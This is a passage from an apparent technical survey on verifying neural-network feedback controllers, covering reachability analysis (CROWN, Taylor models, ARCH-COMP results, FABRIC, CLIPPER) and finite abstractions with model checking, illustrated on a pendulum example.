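This is not a proof, because the network's error has no certified bound. The theorem's assumptions also fail in this example. No controller can keep every trajectory inside the square, and the grid spacings behind the table imply a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1 for the reference controller, which is too small for a controller that holds the pendulum upright. Near the upright position, gravity contributes an acceleration of 19.6 per radian and the input contributes 4 per unit, so any such controller must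 change its output by more than 4.9 per radian. With a Lipschitz constant of 5 and μ = 0.35, the formula gives about 590,000 pieces instead of 235.

### Later work on lattice networks

Lattice networks also help verification because their affine functions can be read from the first layer, and the slope of the steepest one bounds the network's Lipschitz constant. Ferlez and Shoukry (2022) use this bound in *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers*. It is exact if each function is active somewhere, whereas finding the exact constant for general ReLU networks is NP-hard. Since K_N appears in the exponent of the one-period condition, a tighter bound on it permits a larger μ.

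The same paper proves that, for linear plants with a fixed number of state variables, the time to compute the exact set of states reachable in one step grows only polynomially with the size of the lattice network. In tests on 40 networks with 8 to 32 affine functions, the paper's program finished every three-step problem, while the general-purpose tool NNV finished 11 within the limit of four days each. On those 11, the lattice program was between 32 and 5,392 times faster, and its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's. These networks are much smaller than the architecture theorem requires, and the proof does not cover nonlinear plants.

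### Learning the plant instead of the controller

Ferlez and Shoukry use the same argument when the network imitates the plant (system identification). Suppose a network approximates f(x, u) to within μ for all states and inputs, and a controller designed on this learned model meets the specification there with allowance δ. In one period, the real plant and the model drift apart by at most μ·τ·e^((K_x + K_u·K)τ), where K now bounds the controller's Lipschitz constant. If this bound is less than δ, the controller also meets the specification on the real plant, but without the allowance.

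The printed theorem has a factor K_u in front of μ that should not be there, because the error is already in the velocity and does not pass through the input. The factor is harmless if K_u is at least 1, but if K_u is smaller, the printed condition permits too large an error. The theorem also sets the grid spacing from the controller's Lipschitz constant, although the function to be approximated is f. Neither problem affects the small pendulum, where K_u = 1 and both functions have a Lipschitz constant of 2.

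The network now needs a grid over inputs as well as states. For the pendulum with inputs between -2 and 2, the formula gives about 213,000 affine pieces for sin x + u. Certifying μ is also harder than for a controller, because the true f is unknown and no optimisation program can compare it with the network. The bound has to come from measurements and an assumed Lipschitz constant for the plant.

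## Computing reachable sets of the network and the plant

Often there is no verified reference controller, for example when the network learned by trial and error in a simulator. One then has to compute the reachable set of the closed loop directly, which is the set of states the loop can occupy at a given time. Programs can rarely compute this set exactly for a nonlinear plant, so they compute an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and possibly other states. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe at that time.

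For one sampling period, the program has to bound the network's output over a box of states, and then bound the plant's motion under those outputs. If the pendulum's state is in [0.2, 0.3] and τ = 0.1, continuous feedback takes this interval to about [0.181, 0.271], and sample-and-hold control takes it to about [0.179, 0.268]. The interval shrinks in both cases, and a useful method has to reproduce this shrinkage.

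### Bounding the network's output

Interval arithmetic passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. On [0.2, 0.3], the first of the pendulum's two units outputs between 0.2 and 0.3 and the second outputs 0, so the network's output lies in [-0.6, -0.4]. This range is exact, but in other cases interval arithmetic can give a range that is too wide. For example, the network relu(x) + relu(-x) computes |x|, which is at most 0.3 on [-0.3, 0.3]. Interval arithmetic gives each unit the range [0, 0.3] and the sum the range [0, 0.6], because it treats the two units separately, as the layer-by-layer Lipschitz constant does.

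CROWN, the method behind the verifier α,β-CROWN, bounds the output by linear functions of the input instead of constants. In their tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues give the rules for a unit whose input z lies between ℓ and u:

- If ℓ ≥ 0, the unit is always active and outputs z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is always inactive and outputs 0.
- If ℓ < 0 < u, the output lies below the line u·(z - ℓ)/(u - ℓ), which joins the two ends of the graph, and above the line αz for any α between 0 and 1.

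The algorithm works backwards from the output. It replaces each unit in the last layer by its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's weight. This gives a bound in terms of the previous layer, and the algorithm repeats the step until the bound depends only on the network's inputs. One pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. It requires ℓ and u for every unit, which the same algorithm can compute when run on the earlier part of the network.

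For the |x| network, the two upper lines are 0.5x + 0.15 and -0.5x + 0.15. The terms in x cancel, so the sum is 0.3, which is the exact maximum.

If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. Fewer units can switch inside a smaller box, and the lines fit the remaining ones more closely. The program keeps cutting until it has verified every box, found a counterexample or run out of time. The simplest rule is to cut the longest side, but it often works better to multiply each side's length by the slope of the bound in that direction and cut the side with the largest product. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, which is the main reason the method scales. Some programs also split on a unit, treating its active and inactive cases separately.

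### Keeping the input tied to the state

The plant's motion still has to be bounded. A growth bound does this by following one trajectory from the centre of the box and limiting how far any other can drift from it. With the input held at -0.5, the pendulum goes from 0.25 to about 0.2235. Other trajectories start up to 0.05 away, and their inputs differ by up to 0.1. Since the slope of the sine is at most 1, the gap after one period is at most

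0.05·e^0.1 + 0.1·(e^0.1 - 1) ≈ 0.066.

The result is about [0.158, 0.289], which is 31% wider than the original interval, although the true set is narrower than the original. The upper end comes from combining a state of 0.3 with an input of -0.4, which cannot happen because the network outputs -0.6 at 0.3. This error, called the dependency error, arises because the calculation treated state and input as independent.

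Under continuous feedback, the same method does slightly worse. The state falls below 0.2 during the period, so the input rises above -0.4 and its interval must be widened first, which moves the upper end to about 0.298.

Linear bounds avoid the dependency error. CROWN's bounds show that the output on [0.2, 0.3] is exactly -2x, so a pendulum that starts d above the centre receives an input 2d lower than one that starts at the centre. Under sample-and-hold, the gap between the two after one period is therefore at most 0.895·d, the same factor as for small states. This gives [0.179, 0.268], which matches the true set to three decimals.

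Taylor models carry the same information in a more general form. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. If we write the starting state as 0.25 + 0.05·s, with s between -1 and 1, the state after one period is

0.2235 + 0.0446·s, with an error below 0.0001.

The program finds the coefficients by repeatedly differentiating the plant's equation, and bounds the omitted terms over a region that contains the trajectory throughout the step. If the program keeps time as a second variable, the same polynomial also describes the motion between samples.

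Taylor models suit plants better than networks. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* explains that linear Taylor models become too loose when they pass through a network, while higher-order ones take too long. Its method therefore uses CROWN for the network, but forces the upper and lower bounds to have the same slope. These parallel bounds are equivalent to one line plus an interval, which is a linear Taylor model, so the plant calculation can use them directly.

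The choice of slope α can determine whether the computed box shrinks. On [-0.3, 0.3] both of the pendulum network's units can switch. Setting α = 1/2 for both gives N(x) = -2x ± 0.3, and setting α = 1 gives N(x) = -3x ± 0.3. After one period under sample-and-hold, the first bounds |x| by 0.30, so the box has not shrunk, while the second gives the correct bound, 0.27. The second is tighter, even though the network computes -2x, because the extreme positions come from the ends of the box, where the relevant line with slope -3 is exact. Programs therefore tune α for the quantity to be bounded, usually by gradient descent. Splitting the box at zero also solves the problem here, because each half then has the exact bound -2x.

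### From one period to many

To cover a longer time, a program uses the set at the end of one period as the starting set for the next, so any error carries over. If the program treats the input as an independent interval, the pendulum's box widens by a factor of about 1.32 per period. After 11 periods the box extends past x = 1 and the safety proof fails, although the true set has shrunk to less than a third of its original width.

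In two or more dimensions there is a second source of error, called the wrapping error. Suppose a plant rotates the state by 10 degrees per period, and the program encloses the result in an upright square each time. Each square is 1.158 times as wide as the one before. After 36 periods the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is about 200 times as wide as the true set. This happens even if each enclosure is the smallest possible upright square.

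There are three common remedies:

- Use shapes that can turn with the set. Zonotopes, which are polytopes built by adding up line segments, stay exact under rotation. Polynomial zonotopes can also bend.
- Bound the state at a later step directly as a function of the initial state, without forming boxes in between. The literature calls this symbolic reachability, as opposed to concrete reachability, which forms a box at every step.
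- Split the initial set and treat each piece separately. Every piece has smaller errors, but cutting each side of a 12-dimensional box in half gives 4,096 pieces.

One can enclose the full trajectory instead of adding a margin for the time between samples. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, do this for ACAS Xu, where two aircraft flying head-on can get 1,300 feet closer between samples, more than the 1,000-foot width of the collision circle. They also allow for computing time, so the command from one period takes effect in the next.

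All these methods stop at a fixed time horizon. Up to that time, they can check safety and reach-avoid specifications, which combine safety with a deadline for reaching a goal. For the pendulum starting anywhere in [-0.9, 0.9], computing 16 periods is enough to prove that |x| stays below 1 until time 1.6 and is below 0.25 then, but it does not prove "eventually always |x| ≤ 0.25".

Even with a deadline, the usual check for reaching a goal is stricter than the specification. The specification allows trajectories from different starting states to arrive at different times, but the check requires the entire reachable set to be inside the goal at the same time. If fast trajectories leave the goal before slow ones arrive, the check fails even though every trajectory reaches the goal. Splitting the initial set helps because each piece can have its own arrival time.

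### The 2026 competition

ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison of verification programs, has a category for loops with network controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, ran four programs on 12 benchmarks, all on the same hardware:

- CORA encloses both the network and the plant with polynomial zonotopes.
- CROWN-Reach combines CROWN bounds for the network with Taylor models for the plant, and splits the initial set where necessary.
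- JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant.
- immrax combines CROWN with interval or polytope bounds, and handles only continuous feedback.

The table gives times in seconds for most of the benchmarks. The programs disproved the airplane's specification and proved the others, except where noted in the table.

| Benchmark | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
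|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | undecided | 67 | 825 |
| Cart with rotating weight (TORA), ReLU controller | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 | 135 | not verified |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 227, smaller initial set | undecided | no result |
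| Spacecraft docking | 4 | undecided | no result | undecided |
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | undecided |
| Airplane | 12 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty. All three programs disproved the airplane's specification within seconds, because one violating trajectory is enough to disprove it. CORA first simulates random runs. If one violates the specification, CORA confirms that run with a reachability computation, because ordinary simulation has rounding and integration errors. The quadrotor has the same number of variables but meets its specification, so a program has to account for every initial state to prove it. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 1,024 boxes and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the initial set to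 a hundredth of its width in six dimensions.

CartPole, a pole balancing on a cart, has only four variables, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 times. CORA proved the specification only for an initial set with each side cut to 40%, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the high control frequency causes the difficulty, which fits what ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found for the taxiing aircraft.

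Nobody solved the original docking benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. That can't be the whole explanation, because CORA's reachable set diverged over the 40 seconds. JuliaReach proved the specification with the range of initial velocities halved.

The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for the same robot, one trained on single states and the other on whole sets of states. Training on sets makes the network less sensitive to small changes, and CORA verified the set-trained controller about 180 times faster than the other. When designers can choose the training method, that choice may save more time than a better verifier.

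VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system with nine networks, is missing from the table because its pilot may choose among several accelerations at each step. The programs replaced this choice with a fixed rule, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. Two rules and four initial climb rates gave eight cases, of which CORA and CROWN-Reach both found three safe and five unsafe. The three safe results are weaker than a proof of the original specification, which covers every sequence of choices by the pilot.

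immrax entered six cases. It took 0.12 seconds for adaptive cruise control, but it disproved the single pendulum's specification, which the other three programs had proved. Both verdicts can be correct, because immrax assumed continuous feedback and the others assumed sample-and-hold. The competition report is inconsistent about immrax's result on attitude control: its table marks the specification as violated, while the text describes it as verified.

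Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, had used the same benchmarks with the same four programs and a fifth, NNV. The four returning programs solved essentially the same cases in 2026 as in 2025. After its developers rewrote its Taylor-model code, JuliaReach's running time fell from 40 minutes to 14 on the double pendulum and from 232 seconds to 66 on the TORA cart.

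These problems are still small. No network has more than about a thousand neurons, the time horizons run from 0.4 to 40 seconds, and many initial sets are tiny. The unicycle, for instance, starts in a 0.05 by 0.05 region about ten units from its goal.

### Polyhedral enclosures

Instead of passing sets through the loop, one can describe the loop by constraints and let an optimisation program find the extreme states. This tends to be more precise but slower. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, try to reduce the cost with an algorithm called OvertPoly. It treats the nonlinear part of the plant as follows:

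1. Break each formula into functions of one variable. The unicycle's horizontal speed, v·cos θ, consists of v and cos θ.
2. Cut each function where its curvature changes sign. Where it curves upwards, straight segments between points on the graph bound it from above and tangents bound it from below. Where it curves downwards, the roles swap. The algorithm places the points so as to minimise the area between bound and function.
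3. Put the functions on a common grid and combine their bounds at each grid point, for example by multiplying the bounds for v and cos θ.
4. Divide the grid into triangles, or simplexes in higher dimensions, and interpolate between the corners. The region between the lower and upper surfaces is the polyhedral enclosure.

For the pendulum on [0.2, 0.3], one line segment below the sine and one tangent above it are already within about 0.0003 of its true value.

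The enclosure and the ReLU network together form a mixed-integer program. A unit that can switch, with input x between l and u, output y and activity variable z, has the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·z and y ≤ x - l·(1 - z). These force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. Minimising and maximising each state variable gives the box for the next step. Putting several steps into one program preserves the dependence between them but makes the program larger.

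An older algorithm, OVERTVerify, keeps sums and products as separate constraints instead of combining the bounds in advance. The conference version, *Verifying Nonlinear Neural Feedback Systems using Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2026), reports an order-of-magnitude improvement over the previous state of the art. Later measurements in *Closing the Loop* support this for only one of four benchmarks, adaptive cruise control, where OvertPoly took 12 seconds and OVERTVerify took 111. OvertPoly took 562 seconds instead of 984 for the TORA cart and 3,941 instead of 16,348 for the unicycle, and it was slightly slower on the single pendulum.

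### Working from both ends

Forward analysis accumulates error as it advances from the initial set, but also working backwards from the goal or the unsafe region can shorten it. For the pendulum under continuous feedback, every state with |x| ≤ 0.276 is inside the band |x| ≤ 0.25 one period later. The forward sets therefore only have to fit inside |x| ≤ 0.276, and the forward analysis can stop one period earlier.

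Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, combine the two directions. The backward sets need different kinds of approximation for the two halves of a reach-avoid specification:

- To show that the loop avoids a region, one needs all states that might enter it, so the backward set may be too large but never too small. The forward sets must stay clear of the unsafe region, and the last one must also miss these backward sets.
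- To show that the loop reaches a goal, one needs states that are certain to arrive, so the backward set may be too small but never too large. The last forward set must lie inside it.

To compute a large enough set, the algorithm looks for the lowest and highest values of each state variable from which the next state can still land in the target. It must first search the whole operating region, where its bounds on the plant and the network are loose. It therefore repeats the search inside the box it has just found, until a round shrinks the volume by less than about 1% or it has done ten rounds.

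A set that is small enough is harder to find. The most successful of the three proposed methods draws sample states from the large set, keeps those certain to land in the target, and fits the largest possible box inside their convex hull. A forward analysis then has to confirm that the whole box lands in the target, because the samples alone don't prove it.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on the TORA cart, the unicycle and attitude control. For each system, they trained three controllers: one with half as many units as the competition's network, one with the same number and one with twice as many. On attitude control, five backward steps produced an outer box about 2,900 times smaller than the one from an earlier program, HyBReach-MILP, in about a third to two thirds of the time. HyBReach-MILP often hit its time limit, which made its boxes looser. For the inner sets, an earlier method,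 BURNS, found larger boxes on the TORA cart but did not certify them, and it found no usable set for the other two systems.

The full strategy uses mostly forward steps because backward steps take more computation. The ranges below cover the three controllers. The last column adds together the separate runs for reaching and avoiding, while forward analysis needs only one run for both.

| System | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FABRIC, both properties |
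|---|---|---|---|
| TORA cart | 15 + 5 | 2 to 3 s | 17 to 26 s |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 1,158 to 2,928 s | 521 to 793 s |
| Attitude control | 8 + 2 | 5,823 to 7,223 s | 10,808 to 14,841 s |

FABRIC is clearly faster only for the unicycle. For attitude control, it saves time if one needs to verify only the avoid property, which took about 40% less time than forward analysis. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand, and a better split might change these results.

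### Branch and bound on the whole loop

Mixed-integer programs become too slow for large networks. CROWN can handle large networks, but it was designed for networks without a plant. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, combines CROWN with polyhedral enclosures in an algorithm called CLIPPER.

The algorithm unrolls the loop into one long calculation, with a copy of the network and the plant for every time step. To make the plant fit into CROWN, it replaces each polyhedral enclosure by one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, whose slopes can be tuned like α. CROWN can then trace a bound on a late state back to the initial state. The algorithm first computes a box for every step, which it uses to set up the linear bounds. If the boxes already prove the specification, it stops. Otherwise it uses the traced bounds at the steps where the check failed.

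If the bounds are still too loose, CLIPPER can cut the initial set, split on a unit of the network, or cut the range of a state variable at an intermediate step. This last option is not available when verifying a network alone. It tightens every bound that depends on that variable, but later bounds hold only for trajectories that pass through the chosen part, so CLIPPER must recompute them for each part. To choose among the cuts, it uses gradients to estimate how much each would improve the final bound.

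The test used 12 cases from the 2025 competition. In four of them the specification is false, so the programs only had to compute the reachable sets. CLIPPER finished ten cases, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach, OvertPoly and OVERTVerify four each. CLIPPER failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft. It took 79 seconds for the unicycle and 0.7 seconds for the TORA cart, while OvertPoly took 3,941 and 562 seconds.

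CORA was still faster on the unicycle (13 seconds) and on both navigation cases, and it had the smallest final set in six cases, compared with two for CLIPPER. Akinwande and colleagues suspect that the wrapping error put CLIPPER at a disadvantage on the unicycle and navigation cases, because it reports axis-aligned boxes and the set turns as the vehicle changes direction.

A separate experiment compared cuts at intermediate steps with cuts of the initial set alone, allowing 96 pieces each. The intermediate cuts made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller by volume and took 15% to 25% longer. The gain is modest, so most of CLIPPER's speed probably comes from replacing mixed-integer programs with linear bounds.

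### Proofs about a discretised plant

OvertPoly, FABRIC and CLIPPER do not analyse the differential equation itself. They replace it with Euler's method, which assumes that the velocity stays constant during each step:

next x = x + τ·f(x, N(x))

Discretising the plant can change whether a specification is true. In the competition, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved three specifications for the continuous plants, one for the single pendulum and one for each of two TORA controllers. *Closing the Loop* lists all three as false for the discretised versions. For the TORA cart, this may be because a trajectory can pass through the goal between two steps.

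Discretising the plants also affects how the programs compare. CROWN-Reach proved the adaptive cruise control benchmark in 2.9 seconds at the competition. Akinwande and colleagues had to modify it for the discretised version, on which it failed. CORA proved the quadrotor's specification in continuous time but not in discrete time. The ranking in *Closing the Loop* therefore applies to discretised plants, not to the original benchmarks.

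A proof for the discretised plant can still be useful if its difference from the real plant is small enough to treat as a disturbance. For the small pendulum on [0.2, 0.3], Euler's method gives about [0.180, 0.270], while the true set under sample-and-hold is [0.179, 0.268]. The Euler interval misses the lower end of the true set, so it can't be used by itself to prove anything about the real pendulum. Over all of [-1, 1], however, the Euler and true states differ by less than 0.004 after one period. These three algorithms already handle systems with a disturbance term, and if that term is large enough to shift the next state by 0.004, the proof also holds for the real pendulum's sampled states.

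## Building a finite model and checking it

Reachability programs stop at a fixed horizon, so they cannot prove that the pendulum settles and stays settled. A finite abstraction removes the horizon by treating each cell of a grid as a single state and applying the same one-period bounds to every cell. This produces a graph, which a computer can search for infinite runs.

### Laying the grid and drawing the edges

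The construction has four steps:

1. Lay a grid over the state set X. Cells of width 0.1 divide the pendulum's interval [-1, 1] into 20 cells. A point on a border belongs to the cells on both sides.
2. Add one more state, "outside", for everything beyond X. Its only edge leads back to itself.
3. For each cell, bound its image: compute a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach from the cell in one sampling period.
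4. Draw an edge from the cell to every cell that this set touches, and to "outside" if the set extends beyond X.

The resulting model simulates the sampled transition system, with each state x paired with the cell that contains it. If the loop moves from x to x', then x' lies in the computed set, so the cell of x' is a successor of the cell of x. A loose bound can only add edges. To tighten the bound without adding states, Liu cuts the cell into smaller boxes, bounds the image of each and takes the union.

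For the pendulum under continuous feedback with τ = 0.1, the edges are:

| Cell | Image after one period | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| [0.9, 1.0] | [0.805, 0.892] | [0.8, 0.9] |
| [0.8, 0.9] | [0.717, 0.805] | itself, [0.7, 0.8] |
| [0.2, 0.3] | [0.181, 0.271] | itself, [0.1, 0.2] |
| [0.1, 0.2] | [0.090, 0.181] | itself, [0, 0.1] |
| [0, 0.1] | [0, 0.090] | itself, [-0.1, 0] |

The cells between 0.3 and 0.8 follow the same pattern, and the negative cells mirror the positive ones. No edge leads to "outside", which proves the safety part of the specification.

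The procedure in Peper and colleagues' August 2026 tutorial has no "outside" state. It compares each image only with the cells of the grid, so it ignores any part of an image outside X. Their specification requires the wheeled robot to stay in bounds, but a condition on cells can't detect every exit. With 60 cells per axis, each cell measures about 0.8 by 0.7 units, while the robot moves 2.5 units per step. It can therefore leave the field from a cell well inside the border, and the model would not include that step.

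### Searching for a violating run

When each cell's label is taken from its own step, the four cells between -0.2 and 0.2 count as inside the target band, but the cell [0.2, 0.3] does not, because half of it lies beyond 0.25.

A model checker then searches for a run that satisfies the negation of the specification. (Searching for a run that satisfies the specification itself would say nothing about the other runs.) For the pendulum the negation is "eventually outside, or always eventually not in the band". A Büchi automaton with three states recognises it:

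- "Settled": the latest cell is in the target band.
- "Unsettled": the latest cell is on the grid but not in the band.
- "Gone": the run has reached "outside". The automaton never leaves this state.

The last two are accepting, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification.

The checker combines the model and the automaton into a product, whose states are pairs of a cell and an automaton state. The pendulum's product has 21 × 3 = 63 pairs, but only 20 are reachable, because the cell determines the automaton's state and no edge leads outside. With a formula such as "visit A, then B", the same cell can occur in several reachable pairs, because the automaton must record whether the run has visited A.

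The product is finite, so an accepted run must visit some accepting pair infinitely often, which means a path leads from that pair back to itself. Conversely, any reachable cycle through an accepting pair gives a violating run. The checker therefore only has to look for such a cycle, which takes time proportional to the number of edges in the product.

Controller design uses an automaton for the specification itself. The program in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) requires that automaton to be deterministic, and no deterministic Büchi automaton exists for "eventually always". Verification avoids this problem because it can use any Büchi automaton for the negated specification, including a nondeterministic one.

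The search on the pendulum's product immediately finds an accepting cycle. The cell [0.2, 0.3] has a self-loop, an edge to itself, and its pair in the product is accepting, so the checker reports a run that stays in this cell forever. Every real trajectory that starts in the cell leaves it by the fifth sample. No start takes longer than 0.3, from which the pendulum passes through 0.271, 0.245, 0.221, 0.2003 and 0.181.

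The self-loop is still a correct edge, since a pendulum at 0.3 is in the same cell one period later, but the graph doesn't record how long a run has been in a cell. Outside the band, seven cells on each side of zero have self-loops, and a run starting anywhere outside the band can reach one of them. The check therefore passes for only the 4 cells inside the band, although the specification holds from all 20.

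This example also shows a mistake in the tutorial. Peper and colleagues write in two places that the system satisfies its specification if and only if the finite model satisfies the translated one. Only one direction is true, as they state correctly elsewhere. If the model passes the check, the system satisfies its specification, but a failed check does not prove that the system violates it.

### Erasing self-loops

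If every trajectory leaves a cell within some number of steps K, one can delete the cell's self-loop when checking formulas without "next". If the reduced model satisfies such a formula, the sampled system does too.

1. Take any trajectory and list the cells it passes through. The list is a run of the original model, and each visit to the cell in question lasts at most K samples.
2. Shorten every visit to a single entry. The list is still infinite, because another cell follows each visit, and it no longer uses the self-loop. It is therefore a run of the reduced model and satisfies the formula.
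3. The two lists differ only in how often the cell repeats. By stutter invariance, which Krook, Malik and colleagues (2022) quote as a textbook theorem in *Robust Stutter Bisimulation for Abstraction and Controller Synthesis with Disturbance*, the original list therefore satisfies the formula too, and the labels carry the result over to the trajectory.

The argument also covers erasing the self-loops of several cells at once.

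The third step fails for formulas that contain "next". Once the self-loop at [0.2, 0.3] is erased, the cell's only successor is [0.1, 0.2], so the reduced model satisfies "next |x| ≤ 0.25" there. But the real pendulum moves from 0.3 to 0.271, which violates the formula. Peper and colleagues don't restrict erasure to formulas without "next", although none of the formulas in their experiments use it.

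To certify that trajectories leave a cell, one repeatedly bounds the image and keeps only the part still inside the cell. For [0.2, 0.3] this leaves [0.2, 0.271], then [0.2, 0.245], [0.2, 0.221] and [0.2, 0.2003]. Nothing is left after the fifth step, so every trajectory leaves the cell within K = 5 steps. Looser bounds can require more steps. Under sample-and-hold control, the cell empties in four steps with exact images and in seven with the growth bound that treats state and input as independent.

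The same test removes the self-loops from the remaining cells outside the band in at most five steps. Without these self-loops, all edges outside the band lead inwards, so no accepting cycle remains. The 20-cell model is then enough to prove the whole specification for every starting state in [-1, 1].

Erasure does not remove longer false cycles, such as a run that alternates forever between two neighbouring cells. *Solving Two-Player Games under Progress Assumptions* (2023) describes a more general method, persistent live groups, which keeps all the edges and assumes that a run cannot remain in a given group of cells forever while the controller keeps choosing certain actions. For a fixed controller, this means ignoring runs that never leave the group. The method also works with "next", because it removes no real steps from the model, but it still requires a proof that trajectories leave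 the group.

The same kind of false violation can arise without a grid. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) unroll a system of neural-network agents step by step and look for a lasso, a run that returns to an earlier state and so can repeat forever. They compute the sets of states exactly because over-approximated sets can produce false lassos. But their algorithm, as printed, reports a violation of "eventually" whenever the set at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step. This test is invalid even with exact sets, because it doesn't require a single trajectory to return to an earlier state. Suppose a system starts with x in [0.26, 0.3], multiplies x by 0.9 in each step, and should eventually satisfy |x| ≤ 0.25. After one step its states lie in [0.234, 0.27], which overlaps the starting set, but no trajectory ever returns to an earlier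 state.

### Refining along a counterexample

Counterexample-guided refinement, which comes from software verification, makes the grid finer only where a reported run is false. It repeats three steps:

1. Follow the reported run. Start with its first cell, bound the image, keep the part that lies in the run's next cell, and continue from there.
2. If nothing is left at some step k, no trajectory follows the run. Split the cell at step k - 1 so that the part the trajectories reached becomes a separate cell. If the image bound is tight enough, this new cell has no edge to cell k.
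3. Recompute the affected edges and check the model again, until the check passes or the budget for new cells runs out.

(The tutorial's text splits cell k instead. That cannot help, because no trajectory on the run gets as far as cell k.)

For the pendulum, the first step produces the same shrinking sets as the erasure test, so the run that stays in [0.2, 0.3] fails at step 5. Splitting cells helps because a cell loses its self-loop once it is narrow enough for the pendulum to cross in less than one sampling period. Near the edge of the band, cells must be narrower than about 0.026. Wider cells are enough further out because the pendulum moves faster there.

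Suppose each refinement halves a cell. Cutting [0.2, 0.3] gives [0.2, 0.25], which lies inside the band, so its self-loop is harmless. The other half, [0.25, 0.3], needs one more cut. Refining the remaining cells the same way gives 44 cells, and this model passes without erasure. Erasure gets the same result with the original 20 cells, but refinement can also sharpen labels and remove false edges between different cells.

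### Three systems and three ways to bound an image

Peper and colleagues tested the whole procedure on three systems:

- A linear system with two state variables that spirals towards a goal.
- Mountain car, a standard exercise for learning programs, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network trained by trial and error drives it.
- The wheeled robot, with a hand-written controller that steers towards the goal and away from the obstacle.

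One comparison covered three ways to find a cell's successors. The first encloses the cell's image in the smallest axis-aligned box, or in a larger box that is guaranteed to contain it. The second uses a polytope, which follows the image's shape more closely. The third draws random states, simulates one step from each, and records which cell leads to which.

On the spiral, boxes cause the wrapping error. Each step turns a cell by about 21 degrees and shrinks its area to 0.73 times the original, but the box around the result has 1.21 times the original area. Cells had 4.07 successors on average with boxes and 3.64 with polytopes.

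The main measure is the share of truly safe cells that the check verified. A separate analysis on a dense grid estimated which cells are truly safe. Build times are in brackets.

| System | Cells | Boxes | Polytopes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 100² = 10,000 | 0.931 (0.1 s) | 0.941 (1.0 s) | 0.942 (0.8 s) |
| Mountain car | 100² = 10,000 | 0.836 (0.2 s) | 0.891 (2.5 s) | 0.900 (2.2 s) |
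| Wheeled robot | 60³ = 216,000 | 0.217 (9 s) | 0.220 (162 s) | 0.271 (43 s) |

Every method gave poor results for the robot. Better images help, but for the robot, using polytopes took 18 times as long as using boxes and verified almost nothing more.

The mountain-car results for boxes and polytopes may not be proofs. The network scores three actions (push left, coast, push right) and the car takes the highest-scoring one, so the closed-loop dynamics jump wherever the chosen action changes. For nonlinear systems, the tutorial bounds images with either a growth bound based on a Lipschitz constant or a Taylor expansion. Neither is valid across a jump, and the tutorial does not explain how it bounded the images for this network.

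Switching from a full push left to a full push right changes the next velocity by 0.002, which is more than the 0.0014 width of a cell along the velocity axis, so a bound that misses the switch can miss the correct cell. A sound method would use a network verifier to find every action the controller can take in the cell, bound the cell's image under each action separately, and take the union. Without something like this, 0.836 and 0.891 are better read as estimates.

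Erasing self-loops gave these changes:

| System | Boxes | Polytopes | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 0.836 to 0.895 | 0.891 to 0.898 | 0.900 to 0.933 |
| Wheeled robot | 0.192 to 0.196 | 0.195 to 0.401 | 0.240 to 0.630 |

The spiral's results did not change, probably because its few self-loops lie near the goal. The robot's results improved most, except with boxes. There, erasure removed nearly all the self-loops but barely improved the results, probably because boxes create so many false edges that longer false cycles remain. The robot's figures before erasure are lower than in the first comparison, although the tutorial describes the grids as the same. It does not explain the difference, so the gains are comparable only within each row.

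Refinement was much slower in this experiment, with build times of 111 to 113 minutes for the spiral, 77 to 149 for mountain car and 34 to 89 for the robot. The mountain car model started with 400 cells, about two thirds of which had self-loops, and ended with about 6,500. With boxes, its verified share rose from 0.081 to 0.430 in 77 minutes. The uniform grid of 10,000 cells had reached 0.836 in a fifth of a second.

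For the robot, refinement with boxes lowered the share of verified cells from 0.094 to 0.045, which the tutorial describes as essentially unchanged. The share is based on the number of cells, not their volume, so splitting an unverified region into many small cells lowers it even if every verified region stays verified. Self-loops seem to have been the main obstacle for the robot, but the experiments did not combine refinement with erasing self-loops.

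### Why samples give only a statistical guarantee

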